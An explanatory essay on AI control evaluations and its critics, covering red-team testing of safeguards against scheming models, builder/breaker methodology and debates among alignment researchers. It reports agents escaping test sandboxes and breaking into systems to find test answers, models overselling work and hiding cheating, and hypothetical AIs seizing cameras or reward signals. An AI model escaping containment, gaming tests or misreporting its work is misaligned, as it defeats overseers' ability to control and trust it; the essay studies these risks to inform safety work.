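Companies with valuable secrets already treat their own staff in much this way. Shlegeris says that Google tries to make sure no single employee can read a customer's email, rather than relying on never hiring a spy. This requires knowing what an employee with a given level of access could do, which is easier to find out than what that employee secretly wants.

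Trying to give models good aims is still worthwhile. *Near and medium term AI control safety cases* points out that a deliberate catastrophe needs an actor with both the disposition and the capability to cause it, so removing either is enough to prevent one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment, because a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both have failed.

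### What nuclear security does with a similar number

People who protect nuclear plants also have to plan for attackers whose intentions they do not know. In *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, Wyss (2022), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, separates the attacker's question "Would I do it if I could?" from "Could I do it if I wanted to?" He advises against basing long-term decisions on the probability of an attack. To estimate that probability, a planner would have to judge whether some group will exist, want the result, find a weakness, obtain the weapons, accept the likely losses and prefer this target to all others, and world events could change the estimate overnight.

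In *Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, Huning and Harrison (2021) also doubt that anyone can estimate the frequency of attacks with acceptable uncertainty. Engineers can use failure records to predict how often a component will break, but attacks are not random failures. The US authorities therefore test a plant's security against an imagined adversary with fixed characteristics, known as the design basis threat. Analysts estimate the chance that guards will interrupt this adversary in time and multiply it by the chance that they will then defeat it. If both are 90%, the plant's security has an 81% chance of stopping the adversary.

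Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, propose that regulators set a minimum for this number. Under the current rule, a plant may not make its security plan less effective, so any protection it adds voluntarily can become a permanent obligation. This makes managers hesitate to add anything. With a minimum score, they could try an improvement and later withdraw it, provided the plant still passed.

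A control evaluation with a fixed pass mark would give AI companies similar freedom. But a plant that scores well above the minimum can also use that freedom to cut its spending on security, and Pickrell and colleagues list lower costs among the benefits. A score encourages improvement only if someone rewards results above the pass mark or raises the mark over time.

Wyss is less enthusiastic about such numbers and counts the design basis threat among the traditional tools that cause problems, partly because the factors in a security calculation depend on each other. Better defences may deter an attacker or send the attacker to an easier target. A scheming model might likewise hold back until it had a good chance of success. The worst-case bound still holds even then, because it already assumes that the model attacks in the most damaging way the red team can find. The comparison between designs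 is less reliable, since switching from A to B might also change how often the model attacks.

According to *ControlConf 2026*, the question about abilities is likely to help developers improve their own safeguards and help outsiders check them. Redwood Research describes the developers' use as a cycle in which they test a design, repair the weaknesses they find and test it again. For outsiders to check the safeguards, somebody has to require the test, as nuclear regulators do.

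Shlegeris originally hoped that governments would make a control evaluation a standard that companies had to meet. He later became less enthusiastic because he doubted that companies would produce clear safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). He thought that if AI surpassed human abilities within five years, it was more likely than not that no leading company would follow a plan that clear evidence showed would keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% a year. He still thought that about half of control research should make the full set of worst-case assumptions.

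### Builder and breaker

Some alignment researchers use a similar division of labour without running experiments. In his 2021 essay *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano says he alternates between devising a way to train a safe AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it would fail. He wants a method that works whatever neural networks turn out to learn, so a single plausible story of failure rules out a proposal, even if that failure is unlikely to happen.

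For example, an AI might predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan, and people might rate the predicted videos. The AI would then choose the plan with the best rating. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people do, and finds a plan to take control of the cameras and show a fiction more attractive than any real outcome. He did not know whether or when this would happen, but he found nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world, so he looked for a better method.

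Christiano thinks the worst case may be easier to work on. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than predicting how it will behave in practice, and he can use very simple imaginary cases, since a good method should work in those too. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If he failed, he expected to have some simple cases that showed why the problem was hard.

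Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn this into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The AI may know that a thief has tampered with the camera without the people knowing, and the builder must find a way to train it to tell them.

The builder first suggests training the AI on questions so easy that people are sure of the answers, and hoping that it will answer harder ones honestly too. The breaker supposes that the AI and the people think about the world in different terms. The builder says the AI should then learn to translate what it knows into terms the people understand. But the breaker points out that the AI could instead learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe, and say that. Both kinds of AI would give the same answers in training,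 where people are always right. After training, the second kind would report that the diamond was safe whenever the video looked fine.

The builder can now either argue that this story is implausible or propose a new method. Christiano and colleagues set this high standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

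Abram Demski, who also edited the wiki summary of the security mindset, prefers to see this as a cooperative game. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he says both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, but the builder tries to avoid rejecting a good plan while the breaker tries to avoid accepting a bad one, roughly speaking. A good breaker looks for the objection that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that is an encouraging sign that the plan is worth making more precise.

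Demski also allows arguments about probability. Suppose the builder claims that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten coins this happens about once in 1,000 tries, which may be too often if a life depends on it, but with a billion coins the chance is small enough to ignore.

He suggests measuring how robust a plan is by its "safety margin", the number of assumptions that can fail, whichever they are, with at least one argument for its safety still working. Suppose a plan has three arguments, one using assumptions A and B, one using A and C, and one using B and C. If any single assumption is false, one argument still works, so the safety margin is one. A plan with a single argument has a margin of zero, however good the argument is.

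An invented example shows how much a margin of one can help. If each of three assumptions has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, an argument that needs two of them fails 19% of the time. All three arguments fail together only if at least two assumptions are false, which happens 2.8% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if one mistake could make several assumptions false, as a single flaw could expose all seven of Coral's keys. Demski himself warns that people can inflate the margin by counting arguments that don't meet their own standards.

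### One counterexample or a rate

A blue team resembles the builder and a red team resembles the breaker, but the two methods treat a successful attack differently. In Christiano's version of the game, one plausible failure defeats the proposal. Control researchers expect some attacks to work, and Redwood Research counts how often they do and tries to lower that number rather than dismissing the safeguards as worthless.

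They differ because they test different claims. One deceptive model disproves a builder's claim that a training method never produces one. But if a blue team claims that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks, one successful attack in 100 attempts is about what it predicted, though 100 attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

A counterexample can also apply to models that nobody has built. Christiano's story about the cameras will be as relevant to the next generation of AI as to this one. A measured rate of 1% applies to one model, one set of safeguards and one red team's attacks, so a company has to measure it again when any of these changes. On the other hand, builders and breakers could argue for years without helping the company decide which of two safeguards to use next week.

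Evaluators also have to decide which rate to measure. Redwood counts catching a model in the act as a success for the safeguards, because the company would then have clear evidence of a serious problem and would be much more likely to shut the model down. The rate that matters is therefore the chance that the model causes a catastrophe before anyone catches it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the safeguards catch the model the other 99% of the time, the overall risk is 1%. But if they catch it only 9% of the time and the other 90% of attempts fail unnoticed, the model can keep trying, and its chance of succeeding before it is caught is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

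In 2021 Shlegeris wrote that closing only some of a hostile AI's routes achieves little, but in *AI Control* he said that developers could probably reduce the risk a lot by removing the AI's opportunities one at a time. Both can be true, depending on how capable the AI is. Closing most routes is useless if the AI can find any that remain, but if it would miss many of them, each closure makes a successful attack less likely. Redwood accepts that control won't work on sufficiently powerful models. It hopes that companies can first use weaker ones to make later AI safer, for example by speeding up safety research.

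Alex Turner objected that the game encourages researchers to abandon promising approaches because of speculative dangers. Demski replied that a builder who faces a doubtful assumption can test it. But he admitted to a bias against such tests, because he does not see how to apply results from today's systems to much more capable ones with any confidence. Christiano expects that even a method that looks good on paper will need a great deal of practical work, and that experiments may reveal failures nobody had imagined.

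A control evaluation can therefore be part of the kind of argument that Yudkowsky asks for. Nobody has written his short safety story for a model's aims, but evaluators can write a fairly short one for its abilities. It would rest on four claims: the red team is at least as good as the model at finding attacks, training has brought out the model's full ability to carry them out, the test cases resemble the real work, and the attacks succeeded in those tests no more than a stated share of the time.

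Researchers can measure the last of these directly and look for evidence about the others. The assumption about the red team is probably the hardest to defend. Redwood defends it by arguing that the red team has more time to think, knows more about the safeguards, and can try again after failing, whereas a real model might not get another chance.

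## The view that worst-case assumptions mislead research

Some alignment researchers think that treating AI as an opponent misrepresents how models acquire their aims, and so leads people to work on the wrong problems. Quintin Pope made this case against Yudkowsky in 2023, when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. Alex Turner, who shares much of Pope's outlook, complains that researchers add one feared failure to another until their plans no longer resemble anything a developer would build.

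### Training has no plan of attack

Pope thinks the security mindset assumes that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will be hard and which will be useful, and he sees no reason why they should. Few human activities resemble computer security, and machine learning regularly surprises its own experts. For example, swapping parts of a neural network often doesn't change what it does, whereas a rocket with swapped parts would probably fail.

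His main reason is that training involves no adversary. It adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve the network's score on a set of examples. The laws governing this process do not "think back", meaning that they cannot study a researcher's method and look for a way around it. Shlegeris similarly says that training does not search for a hostile model.

Pope concludes from this that a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because it will work just as well the next time. He contrasts it with a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks, which will soon block almost none because attackers adapt to it.

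Whether it is close enough depends on how often developers use it and how much harm a failure would do. If they trained 100 models this way, and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, there would be a 63% chance of at least one bad model. Pope suggests improving the odds by training several models and having them check each other. With three independent models, two or more would be bad only 0.03% of the time. But models trained on similar data with the same method would tend to fail together, as Coral's seven keys did, so the real improvement would be smaller.

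Pope also denies that good values have to withstand every possible attack. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person do something terrible, but decent people try to stay out of such situations. He thinks an AI that knew its weaknesses and wanted to keep its values would protect itself in the same way, and that such an AI would be much easier to build than one with no weaknesses.

Pope cites a remark of Yudkowsky's as evidence that pessimists misjudge what will work. Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method of training AI to produce images, had not worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day. This is only one mistake, and classical learning theorists made a more important one when they expected very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new. Their error is a good reason to distrust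 confident pessimism about machine learning, although they were not reasoning from computer security.

### What Pope concedes

Pope accepts that a serious failure in training could produce a misaligned AI, that this AI would be an adversary, and that the security mindset is appropriate for anyone who faces one. He denies only that this future possibility makes today's work on training adversarial.

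One critic agreed that training is neutral, but described it as a search for any program that scores well on the task developers have set. The critic argued that if most tasks developers might set would lead to an AI with bad aims, they need the security mindset when choosing one. Pope thinks good aims are much easier to reach than that, partly because large models trained on human writing have become better at working out what people meant from limited instructions. Pope and the critic disagree about how often training goes wrong, and neither has measured it.

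Pope's concession covers control evaluations almost entirely, because they assume the model is misaligned. Such a model could study the safeguards and adapt to them, so Pope's comparison with the 99% security product applies to it.

A poor result in a control evaluation is not evidence against a training method, because the evaluation assumes that the model is hostile and doesn't test whether training made it so.

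Pope's argument also affects how much these tests are worth. If only one model in 1,000 is hostile, the worst-case bound makes the risk from hostility look 1,000 times too high, and a company should then probably spend more on preventing ordinary mistakes. His argument gives some reason to expect that few models are hostile, but he does not estimate the share.

### The diamond-seeking agent

In the builder and breaker game, the builder must look for another plan whenever there is a plausible story of how the current one fails. Turner thinks that accounting for one speculative danger after another pushes researchers into a small, contorted part of the space of possible solutions. His example, in a comment on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, is an agent that developers want to care about diamonds.

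The agent first learns by predicting and imitating a fixed set of data. Turner conjectures that by the end of this stage it will know about AI training in general but lack a detailed model of its own training. Developers then reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. Each reward strengthens whatever led the agent to the diamond. If the early rewards strengthen its concept of a diamond, that concept will guide it from then on, and a rival motive such as wanting the reward itself may never develop.

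A breaker would reply that the rewards fit the rival motive equally well. An agent that cared only about reward would also walk to the diamond during training, and might later seize control of the reward signal. Demski says people often mistake this objection for a prediction that the agent will care only about reward. The breaker claims only that the rewards don't rule out that motive, and would object just as strongly to a plan that relied on the agent having it.

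Turner admits that his own argument may be wrong. But he thinks researchers go on to conclude that simple reward training cannot work, and then design very complicated schemes to stop agents from modelling the reward process. He would rather learn which conditions produce which motive. Researchers could take an agent trained by imitation, identify the concepts it uses to make decisions, and see how rewards change those concepts. Developers who had to choose a plan tomorrow would have to accept their present uncertainty, but researchers who can reduce that uncertainty should not reject a plan because of it.

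Two people can draw opposite lessons from the same list of dangers. Suppose a breaker names five independent dangers, each with a 20% chance of being real. The chance that all five are real is 0.03%, so a complicated scheme designed for exactly that case is almost certainly designed for the wrong situation. But the chance that at least one is real is 67%, so a simple plan that any one of them would defeat will probably fail. The complicated scheme is worth having if it also works when only one or two of the dangers are real. Turner worries that researchers will abandon the simple plan without ever learning which dangers were real.

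Demski replies that the game is meant to work like a search, in which researchers examine some plans more closely and can return to ones they had set aside. The builder can defend the simple plan, and Demski suspects that people who treat every objection as fatal are playing badly. Turner agrees that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and that a version in which the builder argues back could be productive.

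They still disagreed about the diamond. Demski suspects that a large enough network contains the unwanted motive by chance from the start, in which case training has to select against it. Turner answers that early training mostly strengthens simple features. He adds that if Demski's argument held, no way of scoring a network's behaviour would be safe. Demski partly accepts this, and expects that developers will need training methods that score what happens inside the network as well as its outputs.

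Turner and Demski also disagree about how much harm a minor unwanted motive would do. Turner thinks an agent can value several things at once, so a stray interest in reward need not push out its interest in diamonds. Demski fears it might. For example, an agent might give 51% weight to one idea of what is valuable and 49% to another, and face two options, one better under the first idea and the other better by the same margin under the second. If it maximises expected value, it will choose the first option every time. An agent that bargained between the two ideas would choose each option half the time, but Demski sees no reason to expect training to produce that kind of agent.

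Turner's experiments could settle some of this for current networks. Demski, who doubts that such results carry over to much more capable AI, compares relying on them to guessing what lies beyond a hill by looking at the near side. He thinks arguments must be unusually rigorous when there is only one chance to get something right. Someone who expects to have time to correct mistakes has less reason to reject Turner's simple plan before trying it.

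Control research also began with a speculative danger. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how the field grew out of taking scheming seriously and asking what could be done about it. This is a good example of speculation leading to experiments, as Turner wants, but it is not evidence that scheming is common.

### When a critic should have to demonstrate the flaw

One way to limit speculation is to give critics no credit until they have made something fail. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, lc compares security researchers who lack this discipline to chess players who "see ghosts". These players imagine attacks that aren't there, get confused about their real weaknesses, and lose.

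lc's example is Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. lc says that attacks like this usually fail in practice because of small technical details, which engineers at cloud companies chose with attackers in mind. Researchers and journalists gain more from announcing such an attack than from explaining why it will not work. Supporters of the rule contrast it with Meltdown, a processor flaw whose discoverers showed that they could steal passwords from another program. The supporters think Intel took Meltdown seriously because of demonstrations like that.

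The rule makes more sense when a critic claims that a particular flaw exists than when a developer claims that a system almost certainly has no serious flaws. A critic can doubt the developer's claim without finding a flaw, because software developers have often been wrong when they made the same claim. Some supporters of the rule reply that AI has no comparable history of failures. Their opponents answer that waiting for such a history would be a bad plan if the failures involved very powerful AI.

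Security specialists don't always wait for a demonstration either, but in the following two cases they had other evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has treated crashes that corrupted memory as security flaws on the presumption that somebody could exploit at least some of them, and it knew of many attacks that had started from similar crashes. Cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on protecting data from quantum computers, when the demonstration they had was a quantum computer that factored 15, because they had a mathematical argument about what a larger one could do. The case for expecting hostile AI has neither a comparable record of attacks nor an argument as exact as the cryptographers'.

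The lack of a demonstration is still weak evidence against a flaw if researchers were unlikely to be able to demonstrate it. Suppose a flaw has a 20% chance of being real, and researchers would have a 50% chance of demonstrating a real one. If they look and find nothing, the chance that it is real falls to about 11%. If they would have succeeded 95% of the time, it falls to about 1%. If the flaw appears only in AI that nobody has built, they could not have demonstrated it, so the chance stays at 20%. A reader who later reviewed lc's essay proposed a milder rule that works better in this case, which is that people should either show a proof of concept or admit that they are unsure.

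Even a working demonstration may not settle the argument. Pope says that people in computer security can usually tell whether they have broken something, while alignment researchers often can't agree. For example, some researchers worry that patterns could form inside a network during training and persist by exploiting flaws in the training process. Someone found an artificial case with 16 dimensions in which this happened. About two and a half years later, someone else tried a version with 1,000 dimensions, still far fewer than a real network has, and got very different results. The new results weakly suggested that the problem shrinks as networks grow, but people still disagreed about what either experiment meant.

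Control evaluations avoid much of this trouble because the teams can agree in advance on what counts as a harmful act. A successful attack shows that the safeguards have a hole, regardless of what anyone believes about how training works, but not that a model would look for that hole without being told to.

### The 2026 incidents

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided some evidence on that last point. During internal tests of their hacking ability, AI agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic has disclosed that its agents also left test environments and entered other systems. European regulators could open investigations of both companies as early as December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,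 2026).

OpenAI's agents were supposed to attack software, though not these systems. OpenAI explained in its first statement that it had asked the models to carry out advanced attacks as a test, without the filters that normally stop them from doing so.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to cheat by finding the answers to their test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept hacking because they thought the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

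This evidence counts against part of Pope's case. In 2023 he wrote that users tried to make a chatbot break its rules, and that the chatbot did not steer itself towards breaking them. In 2026, agents looked for ways around their limits although nobody had told them to. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved, and that training reinforced them. This did not require the training process to be an intelligent adversary. Training rewarded high scores, and some of the models that achieved them were good at finding flaws, which is what Pope's critic was worried about.

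The incident is much weaker evidence of scheming. An agent can cheat on a test without having a hidden long-term aim, and these agents did not act as if they shared a single plan. Some refused to take part because they considered it unethical, and others got in each other's way. OpenAI later found that giving the models the instructions and software setup of its public ChatGPT product could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Pope could reasonably say that this looks more like a bad habit than a hostile purpose. But a schemer might also behave better where it expected closer scrutiny. OpenAI drew many of its conclusions from the agents' written reasoning, which is good evidence only if it reflects their actual reasons for acting.

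The break-ins also show that a model can defeat real safeguards without being a schemer, so a company needs to test its safeguards even if it trusts its model's long-term aims. We cannot estimate from the break-ins how often a hostile model would succeed, because one serious failure does not establish a rate and OpenAI was using weaker protections than it applies to its public products.

*ControlConf 2026* records that, three months before these break-ins, speakers at the conference said most misbehaviour by current AI was not motivated by scheming. OpenAI's account fits that description. The hostile model in a control evaluation therefore poorly represents a typical AI agent in 2026. But the known cases of misbehaviour don't show that scheming is rare, since a model that schemed successfully would not appear among them. They also don't show what more capable models will do.

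Some people who take scheming seriously have become less worried about it. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* lowers its estimate of the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers from about 25% to about 15%. One reason is that the cheating that training now encourages mostly does not favour schemers over other models. The writer still considers 15% high. If the chance is 15%, the worst-case bound overstates the risk from scheming about sevenfold, compared with fourfold at 25%. Critics who think control evaluations are a waste of effort would need evidence that the chance is many times lower.

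## The view that the tests guard against the wrong failure

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to control research in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He calls 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that an early, roughly human-level AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes from a different failure, which control evaluations do not test for.

### Slop, not scheming

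Wentworth starts from a deliberately simple model with two stages. First, companies build AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence comes later, and will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless people have already solved some hard technical problems, which nobody currently knows how to do. As Wentworth understands it, control research is meant to let companies use the early AI to find the solutions.

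Shlegeris had argued for concentrating on scheming because it is the main plausible way for the first extremely useful AIs to cause a catastrophe. Wentworth answers that in his model the main threat to our survival is the stronger AI that comes later. In his view, the early AI matters because people will rely on its safety research when they build the stronger one, so the worst likely outcome is research that is wrong but convincing.

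He calls such work "slop" and illustrates it with AI-made pictures of baby peacocks with fanned-out tails, which real chicks don't have. Someone who has never seen a real chick can't tell that the pictures are wrong, and nobody will be able to examine a real superintelligence before having to make one safe.

In Wentworth's typical story, a company asks its alignment team to use the early AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The AI produces a plausible but mistaken solution. The team has only worked on weaker AI, and it can't test the solution without building the superintelligence it fears. The company decides the problem is solved, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

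The AI may flatter researchers with clever arguments for the ideas they favour. If they ask it to attack its own proposal, they may get reassuring arguments with fatal gaps, because an argument that convinces those particular people is easier to find than a real solution. Researchers may even correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming, but its research could still be wrong.

This company could pass every control evaluation, because the evaluators would count the red team's successful attacks and not honest mistakes in research papers.

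Wentworth thinks adding more stages doesn't help, because each generation of AI then has to get the next one to do sound safety work. If there were five handovers, each with a 90% chance of going well, all five would go well only 59% of the time.

He also doubts that lessons from control research will apply to superintelligence, and says control researchers mostly don't expect them to. His example is an AI whose written reasoning is as long as the records of a whole society, too long for any human to read. Some passage would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was well aligned. People could learn little from the text about what the system actually did, just as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty and still have quite different effects.

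### The risk that the test leaves out

A control evaluation measures only the risk from hostility, which was 0.05% in the earlier example (a 5% chance that the model is hostile times a 1% chance that it then succeeds). Suppose Wentworth is right about slop, and a model that isn't hostile has a 2% chance of leading to disaster. That adds

$$0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.019 = 1.9\%$$

which is 38 times the risk that the evaluators measured. The total is 1.95%, so even the cautious statement that the risk from hostility is at most 1% would badly mislead anyone who took it for a limit on all risk.

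The 2% is invented, but the untested risk would still be larger if the figure were much lower. In this example, that holds whenever a model that isn't hostile has more than about a 1-in-1,900 chance of leading to disaster.

However, the 0.05% is the risk that remains with the company's safeguards in place. If a hostile model would have succeeded half the time without them, the risk from hostility would have been 2.5%, which is more than the risk from slop. The remaining risk may therefore be small because the control work succeeded. That is a good reason to spend the next month on slop, but it doesn't show that the company wasted its time on control.

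The risk from slop is also much harder to measure. Evaluators can agree in advance on what counts as an escape or sabotage. But a flaw in a theory about superintelligence may do no harm until a later model exists, and experts may disagree about whether it is a flaw.

### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris accepted the essay as a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he was not convinced that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks it is clearly valuable to stop early scheming AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, and that sceptics should have to explain why this problem is safe to ignore. He admitted that he had never justified a number in detail, which would require difficult forecasts, such as whether an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence they could not control.

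He also counts getting useful work out of a scheming model as control research. He and his colleagues had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes, because that is technically simpler, but they planned to work more on getting useful research from scheming models. He would also like people to work on getting good research from models that aren't scheming, but he doesn't call that control. He and Wentworth largely agree that control research leaves honest slop unsolved, but they disagree about how much that matters.

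Shlegeris and Wentworth argued over one example, a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out. Shlegeris thought that if people asked the AI to explain its answer, and then asked again in different words, it would struggle to tell the same lie twice. Wentworth replied that the answer to worry about is a natural mistake, or something most experts wrongly believe. Training may have rewarded the model for agreeing with those experts, and it would then give the same wrong answer both times without planning to deceive.

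About eight months after the essay appeared, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their central disagreement but never debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Other readers questioned Wentworth's model. One, who develops safety evaluations, thought the early AIs would only have to build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, which is notably easier than solving the problem of superintelligence. This is probably the best answer to Wentworth, because people can test a slightly better model in ways they cannot test a theory about superintelligence. But it also makes scheming more important, and the same reader thought scheming might be the main reason such successors turn out to be hard to build.

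Another reader complained that several of the failures Wentworth describes are failures of leadership, such as a company that never asks its AI for safety research, and that these would defeat any kind of technical work. Wentworth replied that companies and regulators make better decisions in fields that people understand deeply, such as electrical engineering. He agreed that other areas of safety research have some of the same problems as control.

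### A two-stage example

One commenter assigned probabilities to the risks in Wentworth's model and concluded that society should spend billions of dollars on control as well as on alignment. The commenter assumed a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. In this example, an extra billion dollars for control cuts the early risk to 5% and raises the chance of survival to 0.95%, while the same money spent on alignment cuts the later risk to 98% and raises the chance of survival to 1.8%.

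As the commenter pointed out, both gains are worth a billion dollars if the alternative is extinction. But the gain from alignment is 18 times as large, and even perfect control would raise the chance of survival only to 1%. Someone with only one billion to spend should therefore follow Wentworth and spend it on alignment.

The result depends heavily on the 99%. The commenter assumed that each billion roughly doubles the odds of getting through the stage it is spent on, and doubling the odds helps most where they are worst. With the early risk still at 10%, other figures for the later risk give very different results:

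| Later risk before extra spending | Survival with no extra spending | Survival with $1 billion more for control | Survival with $1 billion more for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

Control is worth 50 times as much in the second row as in the first, because surviving the early stage matters more when there is a good chance of surviving the later one. People who are hopeful about superintelligence therefore have more reason to work on control than people who are nearly sure it will kill us.

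The example also assumes that money is equally effective in both fields. If alignment is so difficult that a billion dollars would only cut the later risk from 99% to 98.94%, the two gains are about equal.

The most doubtful assumption is that control affects only the early stage. If controlled AIs did slightly better safety research and so cut the later risk to 98.9%, control spending would raise survival to about 1.05%, a gain nearly three times the original. But if control somehow raised the later risk by a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.1%, survival would fall to about 0.86%, and the spending would have done harm.

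### Fewer warnings

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control could do harm in this way. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, control may prevent the moderate accidents that would have frightened people into acting, but be too weak to prevent catastrophes. He offers this as a guess about how events will go and says the argument isn't airtight.

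Kulveit points out that seizing power over a society is hard, and gives overthrowing the Chinese government as an example. He therefore expects that without control, most of the AIs it would have stopped would fail anyway, but in public. If a company stops the attempt privately, he expects it to make a bland announcement that its safety systems worked as designed. He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every ten years but not the ones that come every fifty. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so a fifty-year flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

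A critic in the comments replied that companies are more likely to find evidence of misalignment if they look for it. Kulveit's argument depends on accidents that control would have prevented, that would cause a strong public reaction, and that carry little risk of ending in a takeover. The critic could think of few such accidents. A competent hostile AI would probably sabotage work inside the company or secretly run copies of itself there, and outsiders would see neither, so only the company could catch it.

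Kulveit answered that even quite smart AIs may be bad at hiding, and that it matters who has the evidence. Public regulation made aviation safer after people had died, although the underlying problems were already known. He asked whether any AI company would really shut down if it caught its new model sabotaging work. Another reader thought it was wrong to let people walk into a medium-sized disaster because they might learn from it. Kulveit said he wasn't asking anyone to create such disasters.

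The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 support part of Kulveit's argument, because the public heard about them and European regulators began asking questions. He had not expected public accidents until it was too late for them to help. But OpenAI could explain what had happened largely because it had kept records of the agents' reasoning, which is a form of control. Kulveit's worry applies mainly to attempts that a company stops and then keeps quiet about. Requiring companies to publish those attempts would preserve much of the warning without the damage.

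### Misaligned models that do not scheme

By 2026, some leading control researchers were also writing about the kind of failure Wentworth had described. Ryan Greenblatt, who with Shlegeris had made the case for control, reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped before finishing. He once asked a model to combine several approaches to a task and describe how they differed. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating. The model did not clearly point this out, but it immediately acknowledged the cheating when Greenblatt asked.

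Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded these models for work that looked good on tasks that are hard to grade. He doesn't think they had coherent hostile goals or were sabotaging him on purpose. He uses the name "Slopolis" for a future in which very capable AIs still do sloppy work and make it look good, and he considers it similar to Wentworth's fear. He is more hopeful than Wentworth that some employees will notice the problem and that companies can reduce it.

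This is one person's experience of using two models, since overtaken by newer ones, on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that these exact problems would be much smaller within a year. He thought similar problems would very likely remain on tasks where human experts often disagree, and much of the research that Wentworth worries about is of that kind.

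His colleague Alex Mallen studies "fitness-seekers", AIs that mainly want to do well in training and tests. Mallen spoke about them at *ControlConf 2026*, where organisers counted them among the dangers the field had neglected. Fitness-seekers are less ambitious than schemers and less likely to cooperate with each other, so safeguards built for schemers should also work on them. But those safeguards don't help with sloppiness. Mallen expects sloppy work to hold back safety research more than it holds back research on making AI more powerful, because researchers can usually check the latter by seeing whether a test score has gone up.

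Mallen also thinks a fitness-seeker's aims may change during deployment, with one copy becoming ambitious and influencing the others. He suggests control evaluations in which the red team controls only a small share of the model's actions and has to use those to influence the rest. He would put roughly 15% of the effort aimed at fitness-seekers into control and 30% into alignment.

Other researchers are trying to measure such motives directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In one well-known case, an AI was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

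Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, offers early evidence about AI doing safety research. Nine AI researchers working in parallel looked for better ways to train a model without correct labels. Their best method closed 97% of the gap to a model trained with correct labels, compared with 23% for a method that people had tuned. The research cost about $18,000. This shows that AI can do more than produce slop when a score measures its success. The result is consistent with Wentworth's prediction that AIs would make real breakthroughs in fields where people can check the results, while producing slop about alignment.

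*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, explains why work without such a score may be worse when AI does it. Training pressure leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and some of these will look nothing like human mistakes. Some arguments may be too hard for anyone to evaluate. AIs that share weights and training data also tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

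In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is harder to check, because thinking hard about it is a weak test. He suggests that AIs could first do a great deal of experimental work on better ways to check research and detect scheming, and people could then use those methods on the conceptual work. This plan works only if the early experiments are trustworthy, so people would need protection against both sabotage and honest mistakes while the AIs run them.

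## Whether a red team can stand in for a hostile AI model

A company that relies on a control evaluation to guard against sabotage is trusting its red team to attack at least as well as the model would. Suppose the red team's best attack succeeds 1% of the time, but the model could find one that succeeds 10% of the time. The company would then underestimate a hostile model's chance of success by a factor of ten, and the test result would not reveal the mistake.

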